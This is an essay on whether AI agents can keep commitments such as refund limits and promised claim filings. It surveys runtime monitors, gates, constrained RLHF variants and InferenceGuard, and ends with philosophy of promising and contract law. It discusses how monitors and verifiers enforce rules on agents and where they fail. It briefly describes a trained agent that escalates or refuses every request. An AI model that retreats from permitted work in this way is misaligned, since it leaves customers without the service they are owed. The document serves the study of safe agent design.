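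### What stopping an agent can enforce

Even a perfect verifier cannot enforce every kind of commitment if it can only stop the agent. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor checks a program's actions one at a time, using only what has happened so far, and halts the program when the next action would break the rule.

Schneider derives three requirements for a rule that a monitor of this kind can enforce:

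1. It must be possible to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a partial run already breaks the rule, no later action can make up for it. Otherwise the monitor might halt a run that would have turned out well.
3. Every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of actions, so that there is a point at which the monitor can step in.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which rule out some bad event. In "Never refund more than $100 without a manager", the bad event is the call that issues the refund. Once the money has gone out, nothing the agent does can undo the breach, but the monitor can halt the agent just before that call.

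"File the claim eventually" is not a safety property, because no partial run can break it. However long the agent has waited, it could still file the claim with its next action. If a monitor halted the agent for being slow, the agent would never file.

Adding a deadline can turn an obligation into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot make the agent meet it. In a similar example from Schneider, the rule that nobody should have to wait forever for a resource is not a safety property, but it becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. Likewise, "file the claim today" is clearly breached if the claim is still unfiled when midnight passes. The monitor cannot prevent that breach by halting the agent, because time still passes and the claim stays unfiled. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

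Halting an agent more often never breaks a safety property, and running several monitors together enforces all their rules. The company can therefore put a grammar, a gate and a verifier model in front of the refund tool without weakening any of their guarantees. But each check can add wrong rejections, which count against the promise to file.

The first requirement also excludes rules about rates. A rule that at most one refund in 1,000 may be unauthorized applies to many runs together, so no single run can satisfy or break it. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all unauthorized refunds. Per-instance reliability is therefore the natural target for a restraint commitment enforced by a monitor in Schneider's sense, while the company has to measure policy-level reliability.

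To enforce a performance commitment, software must be able to take actions itself, as well as stop the agent's. Basin et al. (2012) describe work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can also insert their own actions. The company could schedule a program to check at five o'clock whether the agent has filed every promised claim, and to file any missing ones using the details customers have supplied. The program doesn't depend on what the model writes that afternoon, but it still needs complete details and a running claims system.

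## Optimizing for each response instead of the average

Grammars, verifiers and scheduled programs enforce a commitment from outside the model. A company that can train the model may also reduce how often it generates responses that break the commitment. How well this works depends on whether training limits the average harm or penalizes every response that breaks the commitment.

### A limit on the average cost

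Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses people would prefer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If one score covers both helpfulness and safety, a harmful response can earn a high score by being very helpful.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness independently, and the researchers used the judgments to train a reward model R(x, y) and a cost model C(x, y). The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. They first wrote down a strict goal:

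maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

This is the support standard, with the cost model deciding what counts as a breach. But reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee something about every possible response, so they replaced the strict limit with one on the average:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

where d is an adjustable margin. To solve this problem, they maximized E[R] − λ · (E[C] + d). The penalty weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

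After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' evaluation prompts, according to human labels. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Limiting the average cost remains common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard form of the problem.

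### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

Suppose the refund agent answers two messages, and the average violation score of its responses must not exceed 0. It refuses the first request, which scores −1, and approves a forbidden refund on the second, which scores +1. The average is 0, which meets the limit even though the second response broke the rule. If the first refusal were firmer and scored −10, the second response could score as high as +10 and the average would still meet the limit.

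Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method replaces each cost with

{C}⁺ = max(C, 0)

The two costs become 0 and 1, and their average of 0.5 is over the limit. Because these costs are never negative, their average is zero only if every cost is zero, so limiting the average to zero also limits the cost of each response to zero.

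In each training step, the method sorts a batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe ones only for helpfulness, so making a refusal firmer gains nothing. It trains on the unsafe ones both for helpfulness and to lower their cost, which is weighted by λ. Whenever a batch contains a violation, λ grows, up to a maximum, and it never falls.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
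|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below the limit of 0, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. Rectified training cut this to 8.5%. It also made both models slightly more helpful than before, whereas Safe RLHF made them less helpful. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. The cost model in the table also guided the rectified training, so the safety rates it gives for that training are probably too high.

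Neither method reached 100%. Training alone could not get a softmax model to 100%, because the model always gives harmful strings a positive probability. Training can also penalize only the violations it samples, so it may never correct very rare ones.

### Training on the worst few percent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, falls between the average and the strict limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that uses CVaR to optimize the average over the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt.

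Suppose a breach has a penalty of 1, any other response has a penalty of 0, and the agent breaks the refund limit in 0.1% of its responses to a message. The average penalty is 0.001, but the average over the worst 1% of responses is 0.1, because one in ten of those is a breach. Using the worst 1% therefore makes these rare breaches count 100 times as much. The agent approves the persuasive request 52% of the time, so all of the worst 1% of its responses to that request are breaches. This would still be true if training cut approvals to 10%, so the measure would not reward that improvement. Scaling the penalty with the severity of the breach partly avoids this problem.

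Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of a model's safety costs with that of a reference model. They want the new model to have a lower cost at every percentile, so that its median response is safer than the reference model's median response and its worst 1% are safer than the reference model's worst 1%. They optimize a weaker constraint, which adds up the improvements across percentiles and counts any deterioration as zero. A model could therefore satisfy it by making ordinary responses much safer, even if its worst responses got worse. Giving more weight to the highest-cost percentiles reduces this risk.

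### A budget that must not run out

Ji and colleagues require the limit to hold with probability one. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights alone and controls how it generates text. The theory behind it has five steps:

1. Start each response with a safety budget z₀ = d.
2. After each token, subtract its safety cost: zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ. (The full formula also includes a discount factor, which they set to 0.999.)
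3. Add the remaining budget to the state, next to the prompt and the text so far, so that the choice of the next token can depend on it.
4. Charge the ordinary task cost, which is lower for more helpful responses, while the budget is positive. Charge an infinite cost once it is zero or less.
5. Find the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

If the refund agent has a budget of 100 and each refunded dollar uses 1 unit, a first refund of $90 leaves 10. A second refund of $90 would bring the budget to −80 and make the cost infinite. The budget also rules out splitting a $180 refund in two, if both halves draw on the same budget.

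If a policy has any positive probability of exhausting the budget, its expected cost includes that probability times infinity, which is infinite. A policy with a finite expected cost therefore exhausts the budget with probability zero. A finite penalty does not guarantee this. With λ = 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of a violation with a cost of 1 lowers the training objective by only 0.001, and a slight gain in helpfulness can outweigh that.

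The proof also requires that safety costs are never negative. Otherwise, harmless text could refill an exhausted budget, allowing safe sentences to offset unsafe ones within a single response.

A plain softmax policy gives some probability to every over-budget text, so its expected cost here is infinite. InferenceGuard therefore has to search for a response instead of sampling one. It generates 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them, keeps the best 32 and extends those. A separate critic network with about 0.7 billion parameters helps with the scoring. It takes the model's internal state and the remaining budget as input, and predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how good the finished response will be. If every continuation looks unsafe, InferenceGuard tries again and blocks the tokens that the failed continuations used at each position.

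Ji and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test prompts, many of which ask for harmful help. They used Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, which had earlier safety training. They also tested "best of N", which generates N complete responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. One version subtracts a fixed penalty for safety costs from the score, and the other rejects responses that exceed the budget.

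| Model | Method | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500, fixed penalty | −1.44 | 54.0% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500, budget | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | None | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best of 200, fixed penalty | −3.62 | 85.8% | 58 |
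| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best of 200, budget | −2.98 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

For both models, best of N with a fixed penalty had the lower average cost, but best of N with a budget kept more responses within the limit.

### Why a guarantee of 100% gave 91%

According to the theorem, responses stay within the budget with probability one, but 9% of Alpaca's responses exceeded it. The theorem applies to the optimal policy, and only if some policy has a finite cost, so a compliant continuation must exist. That is rarely a problem for text, because the model can refuse. But the search can miss a compliant continuation, because it examines only a small sample of the possible ones. If it has found no safe continuation after the last retry, InferenceGuard keeps the unsafe ones and continues. This probably happens more often with Alpaca, which exceeds the budget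 in 70% of its ordinary responses, than with Beaver.

A company could change that last step so that the system sends a fixed refusal whenever the finished response is over budget. Then no over-budget response would reach a customer. But this is a verifier with a safe default, and it would work just as well without the theorem. The search would still be useful, because it makes a compliant and helpful answer more likely.

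The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the cost model. The most broadly trained cost model in *Safe RLHF* agreed with human safety labels on 85.83% of test responses. As with any imperfect verifier, searching through many candidates can turn up harmful ones that the cost model wrongly accepts. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to measure the results, so the 100% for Beaver means that the search always satisfied the cost model. Even by that measure, 3,400 responses without a failure would only show that the true failure rate is below about 0.09%, by the rule of three. The table's negative average costs also show that the cost model can give negative scores, which the proof does not allow, so the theorem does not strictly apply unless the system clips them to zero.

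An ordinary program can compute the cost exactly for a refund limit, which removes most of these doubts. A performance commitment is harder because an empty response has zero cost. One comparison method, guided only by the cost model, kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within budget, but its average reward was close to zero. When asked about selling counterfeit goods, it produced an ungrammatical fragment. The company could assign an infinite cost when the agent ends its turn without filing a promised claim. The search would then have to find a response that calls the filing tool.

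### Training for success on every attempt

An agent that promises to file claims has to succeed every time, but training it directly for pass^k, the probability that it succeeds on all k attempts at a task, is a poor way to achieve this. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ, and a small increase in p raises it by k · pᵏ⁻¹ times as much. For k = 20, this factor is 16.5 at p = 0.99 but only 0.00004 at p = 0.5. Training would therefore mostly improve the tasks that the model already completes almost every time and do little for those it fails half the time.

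Training for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, has the opposite bias and concentrates on tasks the model nearly always fails. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can lower the success rate of single attempts.

Taking the logarithm removes the problem with pass^k. Since log(pᵏ) = k · log(p), maximizing the sum of log(p) over all tasks also maximizes the chance that every attempt at every task succeeds. This objective weights a small increase in p by 1/p, so tasks with more failures get more weight.

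Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use an objective of this kind. They distinguish success, error and a safe fallback, such as undoing changes or handing the task to someone else. For each task, their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) · log(p_S) + c · log(1 − p_E)

where p_S and p_E are the probabilities of success and error, and c sets how cautious the model should be. If an error means a broken commitment, then p_E is the violation probability v(x). Added up over many messages, the second term is the logarithm of the chance that one run on each message produces no breach at all.

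The more obvious method is to give a reward of 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error. Arora and colleagues tried this in a maze where an agent could look for the exit or retreat to a safe square nearby. With a fallback reward of 0.3 or more, the agent soon retreated every time. With 0.1, it almost stopped retreating. Once one outcome has nearly all the probability, ordinary training has almost no signal left to change it. A refund agent trained this way might escalate every request, which would respect the refund limit but file no claims. In the new objective, log(p_S) falls toward minus infinity as successes disappear, so training continues to push the agent toward success.

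On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GracefulRL's most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have declined to answer at least 73% of the time. It learned when to decline without labels showing which problems were too hard. The models were small, with up to 4 billion parameters in the comparisons with another method.

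Training for the average reward can also make models more consistent. In tests on speeding up computer programs, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it reduced the entropy of a model's outputs, a measure of their variety, by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The model settled on the most dependable kind of answer and stopped giving the excellent but riskier ones. If the dependable answer keeps a commitment, this consistency helps the model keep it every time.

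Some methods improve results over repeated attempts without directly training for that. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) raised accuracy on the worst of 32 samples by 6.1 and 7.8 percentage points for two small mathematics models. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer stretches of agents' work mostly turned occasional successes into repeatable ones.

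Even strong agents still do worse when they must succeed in every run. In *GRADUS* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 89% of its runs on τ²-bench, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 90%. But it succeeded in all three runs on only 78% of the tasks, compared with 82% for Opus.

Training also needs some successes to start from. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with small models in a puzzle environment. When the right action was rare at first, the model in each training run either learned it or failed completely. The expected number of early successes, computed before training, predicted in which of 400 runs the model would learn the action.

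### Inputs unlike the training prompts

Training optimizes over the prompts in its dataset, but customers can write anything. The evidence that safer behavior carries over to new prompts is encouraging but limited. Chittepu and colleagues tested their model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data, and report that it was more robust than a model trained with Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge responses to prompts that mostly came from other datasets too. Rectified training still did better on those prompts, but 28% to 31% of the responses were unsafe.

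In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) had a system learn safety rules from good and bad examples. It committed fewer violations after the danger zones moved, but this result comes only from a small text-based navigation game. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to future work. Their critic learned from responses to the training prompts, so its predictions may be worse on unusual prompts.

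Another approach is to optimize separately for each prompt as it arrives. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) slightly change the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. They generate responses, score them with OpenAI's moderation service, and adjust the numbers until the harm score is low, usually within two steps. This removed nearly all the flagged responses from five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, including responses to jailbreak prompts.

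The researchers optimized against the same moderation service that they used to evaluate the results, so any harmful response it misses counts as safe. They also drew only three responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, and three is too few to reveal rare failures.

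## Can a model owe the act itself, or only a good record?

A model can arguably owe people the act itself, even though training makes broken commitments rarer but not impossible. If it owed only a good record, a customer whose claim the agent forgot would have no complaint as long as the agent filed nearly all the others.

This conclusion confuses what a company can guarantee with what it, or its agent, owes. The technology mainly affects what the company can guarantee, and even there the case for the policy-level view depends on which commitment is at issue.

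### Three arguments from the technology

Softmax gives every breach some probability, so for a network with plain sampling, the most anyone can state is how likely a breach is. But customers deal with a whole system, and a mask or a sound verifier can make that system meet the support standard even though the network alone does not.

Masks and verifiers can also fail because of software bugs or hardware faults. But engineers can find a bug, fix it and sometimes prove that it is gone, whereas the tail of a softmax distribution remains however well the network works. A cash machine's withdrawal limit also depends on software, yet most people would say the limit applies to every withdrawal.

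Another argument is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Greedy decoding on a deterministic server gives each message exactly one answer, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. A company that tested a billion of them every second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁸. It can only test a sample, and n tests without a breach support only an upper bound of about 3/n on the breach rate.

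A gate avoids this problem because its decision does not depend on how the customer words the request. The refund gate reads the proposed call and the record of approvals, so an engineer has only three cases to check. The gate allows refunds of up to $100, allows larger ones with an approval on record, and blocks larger ones without an approval. Every possible message leads to one of these cases or to no refund call. The proofs Claude wrote for open-source libraries likewise cover every input up to 64 megabytes without testing each one.

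The third and strongest argument is that many commitments, such as a promise not to mislead customers, are too vague for a program to check. Suppose the agent writes, "Most refunds arrive within five days." This is true, but it misleads a customer if the agent knows that the customer's bank takes three weeks and doesn't say so. Whether a reply misleads depends on what the customer already believes, what the agent left out and what the customer is about to do. Nobody can write B(x, y) for this commitment as a program, so neither a mask nor a sound verifier can enforce it. A second language model can judge the replies, but it also misses some violations.

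Even a narrower standard can be hard to check automatically. In Tang and colleagues' study of empty promises, two people labeled replies independently and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The automatic checker caught 92% of the replies they marked as failures, but 31% of the replies it flagged were fine. These results suggest that a standard can be clear to people before anyone can write a program that applies it reliably.

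A company can still turn parts of a vague commitment into exact rules. For example, it could require the agent to copy refund deadlines from a database and have a program check the deadline in each reply against the database. This prevents wrong deadlines but not misleading omissions. For whatever the exact rules don't cover, the company can only measure how often the agent breaks the commitment and reduce that rate. A low rate doesn't make a misleading reply acceptable, because a customer who loses money over it has been misled even if every other customer got an accurate reply.

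### What a company can guarantee

Commitments fall into four kinds according to what can enforce them.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Means of enforcement | What the company can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on form | No refund call contains an amount above $100 | Mask | Every output, if the grammar and software are correct |
| Rule about recorded facts | No refund above $100 without a manager's approval | Gate | Every call that passes through the gate, if its code and records are correct |
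| Open-ended standard | Never mislead a customer | Training, judge models, human review | No single output, only a measured rate |
| Performance that depends on the world | File the claim today | Scheduled programs, retries, staff | An attempt, but not its success |

The refund limit is a rule about recorded facts, because it allows larger refunds with a manager's approval. If the company dropped that exception, the limit would become a rule about form. A ban on helping customers get around the limit would be an open-ended standard, because splitting a refund and issuing store credit are only two of many ways to get around it.

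Keeping a promise to file a claim depends partly on systems the agent doesn't control. Software can ensure that the filing tool gets called by five o'clock, but it cannot keep the claims system running. If that system is down for one whole day in 1,000, no improvement to the agent will get more than 99.9% of claims filed on the promised day. The company could promise less, for instance to submit the form by five and alert a colleague if the system returns an error. That promise is easier to guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that the claim is filed, which is what the customer wanted.

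Software that files a promised claim must also check whether the customer still wants it filed. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated office chat. The agent promised one person, say Alice, that it would do something later, such as book a room once an agenda was final. Then someone told the agent to cancel. Only Alice, a person she had named, or someone the operator's policy authorized could release the agent from its promise.

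When the instructions did not state who could cancel a promise, models made opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person it had promised canceled directly. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a colleague with no authority canceled it.

The researchers then gave five models a ledger in which to record each promise and any cancellation. On its own, the ledger made most models much less likely to act on a canceled promise, but they recorded cancellations from unauthorized people as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. Adding a one-paragraph rule about who may cancel a promise helped. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the rule and the ledger, compared with 49% with the rule alone.

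A program that files forgotten claims at five o'clock would need a similar record, or it might file a claim that the customer had withdrawn. If the agent writes the record, the program will act on any mistakes the agent makes in it. A cancel button that only the customer can press would record the withdrawal in a form that a gate can rely on.

### Whose commitment a gate keeps

Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden 400-dollar refund and the gate blocks it. No money leaves the company, so a commitment has been kept, but it is not obvious whose commitment it was.

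The model has some claim to credit for keeping the commitment, because the words "I never approve large refunds without a manager" came from the model and its policy determines how often the gate has to step in. Tang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both define a commitment as something the agent owes. Crediting the model makes sense when it escalates a request without prompting from the gate, but much less sense when the gate blocks its call. A clerk who types in a forbidden refund that the till rejects has not kept the rule. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* uses the term "mere conformance" for compliance by an agent that holds no commitment to the rule, and does not praise it. The blocked call also matters in practice, because the same model may later run in a system without a gate.

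The deployed system has a better claim in this instance. The limit concerns refunds that take effect, and the system as a whole issued none. An engineer can also prove that the system keeps the rule. But it is hard to see how a bundle of weights, programs and tools could owe anything, since it cannot apologize or pay compensation. Its boundary is also arbitrary, because if a manager's approval is part of the mechanism, the manager may be part of the system too.

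The operator, the company that runs the agent, chose the model, wrote the rule and installed the gate. It can also pay when something goes wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's words as the operator's own. Jake Moffatt, a passenger, had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling, but the airline did not accept applications after travel.

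Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

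When a customer seeks compensation, the commitment is the operator's. An engineer checking whether a forbidden refund can happen has to examine the whole system. Someone deciding whether to use the same model elsewhere should look at what the model proposed, including the calls the gate blocked.

### What "can" requires

If "ought" implies "can", and "can" means a guarantee of success, the refund agent under plain sampling owes neither restraint nor filing. People would have few obligations on that reading too. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, discusses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it on that occasion, with conditions exactly as they were.

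Some philosophers reply that Austin had only a general ability to hole such putts, much as a tennis champion who is ill in bed has a general ability to serve fast but cannot serve today. On their view, being able to do something on a specific occasion may require that one cannot fail at it. Combined with "ought implies can", this has the odd result that whenever an unlucky draw of tokens led the refund agent to breach its commitment, the agent was unable to comply and so had no obligation to do so.

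Storrs-Fox instead holds that abilities come in degrees. A professional golfer's ability to hole the putt is less likely to fail than Austin's, though both can do it. The question for "ought implies can" is then how fallible an ability can be and still support an obligation.

Storrs-Fox rejects measuring fallibility by the share of attempts that fail, because a person may also fail to make the attempt, for example through distraction. Similarly, if every call to the filing tool succeeds but the claims agent fails to make the call in 5% of runs, its success rate per attempt is 100%, yet 5% of customers have no claim on file. The violation probability v(x) includes these failures because it counts every run.

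*Non-ideal accessibility* gives a formal version of the idea that "can" means "probably succeeding if you try". An outcome S is accessible to a person if

P(S | A) > z

where A is the action most likely to bring S about and z is a threshold that depends on the stakes. Suppose you have a 40% chance of finishing a marathon if you try. If a blackmailer will kill four of your friends unless you finish, the threshold might be 20%, and you ought to run. If colleagues will give $1,000 to charity, it might be 80%, and you have no obligation.

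This rule, applied directly to the refund agent, excuses the agent where customers or the company most need protection from its mistakes. The agent keeps the limit 99.7% of the time on an ordinary request and 48% of the time on the persuasive one. With a threshold of 80%, it would be obliged to refuse the ordinary request but not the persuasive one. The company cannot use this excuse, because the action most likely to prevent the refund is to install a gate, and a sound gate succeeds with probability one.

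Vranas requires only that an agent have the ability and opportunity to do what it owes. An agent with a working filing tool and the customer's details has both, even if it sometimes fails to call the tool, so it can owe the filing. If an agent has no means of filing, it can't owe the filing, and the fault lies in having promised it.

In later work, Vranas (2018) proposes that having a conditional obligation requires being able to avoid violating it. Suppose you must vaccinate someone tomorrow if you make a vaccine today. Even if you can't make one, you can comply, because you violate the obligation only by making the vaccine and then failing to use it. The refund limit is also conditional, because the agent needs a manager's approval only if it approves more than $100. When no manager is on duty, the agent can comply by approving nothing. Similarly, an agent that cannot file claims can comply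 with "if you promise to file, then file" by not promising. Once it has promised, it can no longer comply this way.

An agent may have a duty not to do something even if it cannot avoid doing it. *Non-ideal accessibility* mentions an argument by Peter Graham that only positive obligations, which require us to do something, imply "can". On this view, we ought not to kill even if we can't help it, but we ought to give to charity only if we have the money. If Graham is right, the refund limit binds even an agent that cannot guarantee compliance.

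### Promising what one may fail to do

People are fallible too, and we still hold them to each promise. A clerk who forgets one claim in 1,000 has broken a promise to the customer who filed it, and we wouldn't say that the clerk owed only a 99.9% success rate. Human errors may also be partly random. Storrs-Fox describes actions as the product of long sequences of mental steps, any of which can go wrong because of random variation in neural processes. So random token sampling alone doesn't show that a model's obligations must differ in kind from a person's.

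Blame is harder to settle. *The fallibility paradox* presents a hypothetical person who repeats a demanding task many times and is deeply committed to doing it well. The processes that produce this person's actions are extremely reliable on every trial, but over a long enough series a few errors are inevitable. According to a popular theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons. The theory seems to make this person responsible for errors that nobody in the same position could entirely avoid. The paper describes this result as highly counterintuitive.

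A clerk who forgets one claim in 1,000 may not deserve blame, but still owes the customer an apology and a filed claim. The comparison with people supports the view that a promise covers each act more than it supports the view that every breach deserves blame.

It is also unclear whether someone who expects occasional failures should promise at all. Marušić describes the problem as a dilemma: promising to succeed seems insincere if you believe you may well fail, but if you believe you will succeed, you seem to be ignoring the evidence. *The Promising Puzzle* points out that many of our most important promises are of this kind, such as promises to stay faithful or quit smoking, so we would lose a lot by refusing to make them.

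Marušić's answer depends on what is up to us. In an interview with Marshall in *evidence agency and bad faith*, he imagines someone who wants to run a marathon that assigns places by lottery. This person has an 80% chance of getting a place and, with a place, an 80% chance of running. The lottery is outside the runner's control, so the decision to run has to be conditional on getting a place. But deciding to run on condition that one runs would make no sense. The runner should treat the 20% chance of failing to run as a sign of how hard the project is, and then decide whether it is worth the effort. If it is, the runner can rationally believe they will succeed, and promise to, against the evidence.

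It is hard to say which of these two uncertainties the refund agent's failures resemble. When sampling picks "approve" despite a probability of 0.3%, a random number determines the outcome after the network has finished its computation, which looks like the lottery. When a story about a medical bill makes approval more likely than refusal, the failure looks more like giving in to temptation, which Marušić says works through our agency. His defense, if it extends to models at all, would therefore cover the persuasive story better than the random draw. But the defense applies to agents that can settle what they will do by weighing practical reasons, and whether a language model can do this is an open question.

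The company is in a simpler position, because it controls the gate, the tools and, with some models, the temperature. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that promising only to try is always wrong when the act is entirely up to us, because it makes a failure we could choose look like bad luck. A company that says its agent "tries" to respect a limit that a gate could enforce is open to this criticism. "We'll try to file your claim today" is more defensible, since the claims system may fail. Marušić warns that even then, such a promise can burden the person who receives it. Here, the customer would have to check that evening whether the claim went through.

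D'Cruz and Kalef reply that a promise invites someone else to rely on it. A friend whose old car often fails to start should promise only to try to pick you up from the station, so that you can plan for a taxi. They apply the same reasoning to failures within a person's control. A professor who habitually procrastinates should not promise to write a review, however important it is, without a plan good enough to outweigh that record.

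For a customer-service agent, D'Cruz and Kalef seem to have the better argument, because customers need to know whether to make other arrangements and gain little from an agent's show of resolve. A company whose agent often forgets to file claims should tell customers so, unless it has a plan that changes the evidence about whether claims will be filed, such as a program that files forgotten ones at five o'clock. The company could then reasonably let its agent promise outright.

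### The case for judging the policy

The best argument for judging policies comes from the philosopher David Gauthier and does not depend on the technology's limits. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked why a self-interested person should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more. He answered by comparing dispositions instead of single acts. A straightforward maximizer breaks an agreement whenever doing so is to their benefit. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people who seem likely to keep theirs, and so gets opportunities to cooperate that the straightforward maximizer loses.

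Suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner pays 1, mutual cooperation pays 2/3, no cooperation pays 1/3, and being the victim of exploitation pays 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one fools and exploits that person with probability q. In all other cases there is no cooperation. The average payoffs are

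constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained disposition does better when p/q > (1 + r)/r. If half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), p must be more than three times q. Trustworthy agents therefore do better if others can usually tell who is trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to keep each agreement that the disposition requires one to keep.

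This reasoning fits language models well in one respect. A company that trains or buys a model chooses a policy, while people can change their dispositions only slowly. The company can also run the model thousands of times before relying on it. If the model behaves the same way once deployed, these tests reveal its disposition far better than an interview reveals a job applicant's. Someone deciding which model to deploy therefore has good reason to compare policies.

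Derek Parfit objected that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it produces are irrational. Someone might benefit from becoming a person who always ignores threats, because fewer people would then threaten them, but ignoring a real threat could still be a terrible mistake. Similarly, even the best available policy may produce a run in which an agent breaks a promise by not filing a claim it should have filed.

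Gauthier's theory does not excuse that run either. He recommends a disposition to keep each agreement with a cooperative partner, not just enough of them to keep the number of breaches low. The violation rate is a count of individual breaches, so there would be nothing to count if one forgotten claim broke no commitment.

A good average also does not make up for forgetting one customer's claim. On the account that Wei and colleagues draw from the philosophy of promising, a promise gives a particular person the power to release the one who made it. The 999 customers whose claims the agent filed cannot release it from its promise to the thousandth. Their good experiences are a reason to use the agent again, but do not reduce what it or the company owes the customer it failed.

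### Duties of result and duties of best efforts

Contract law distinguishes promising a result from promising to make an effort. The intergovernmental organization UNIDROIT sets out the difference in its model rules for international commercial contracts (UNIDROIT, 2016, Article 5.1.4). A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances.

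The official comment in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* illustrates this with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000. It has failed to perform, however hard it worked, unless the rules on events beyond a party's control excuse it. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales. It doesn't have to reach a particular sales figure, but it must take reasonable steps such as advertising and visiting customers.

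Even a duty of best efforts concerns the effort a party made under a particular contract, not its average across contracts, so a distributor that neglected one client could not defend itself by pointing to its work for others. The duty is closer to the policy-level view in one way, because it depends on how the party went about the task and allows for careful work that fails.

When a contract does not make clear which duty applies, Article 5.1.5 of the UNIDROIT rules lists factors to consider: the wording, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved, and the other party's influence over the outcome. In one of the comment's examples, a space agency that agrees to put a satellite into orbit owes only the care that such launches require, because 22% of past launches have failed. A supplier that promises 20 tons of steel on June 30 owes the steel, because delivering it is fairly simple.

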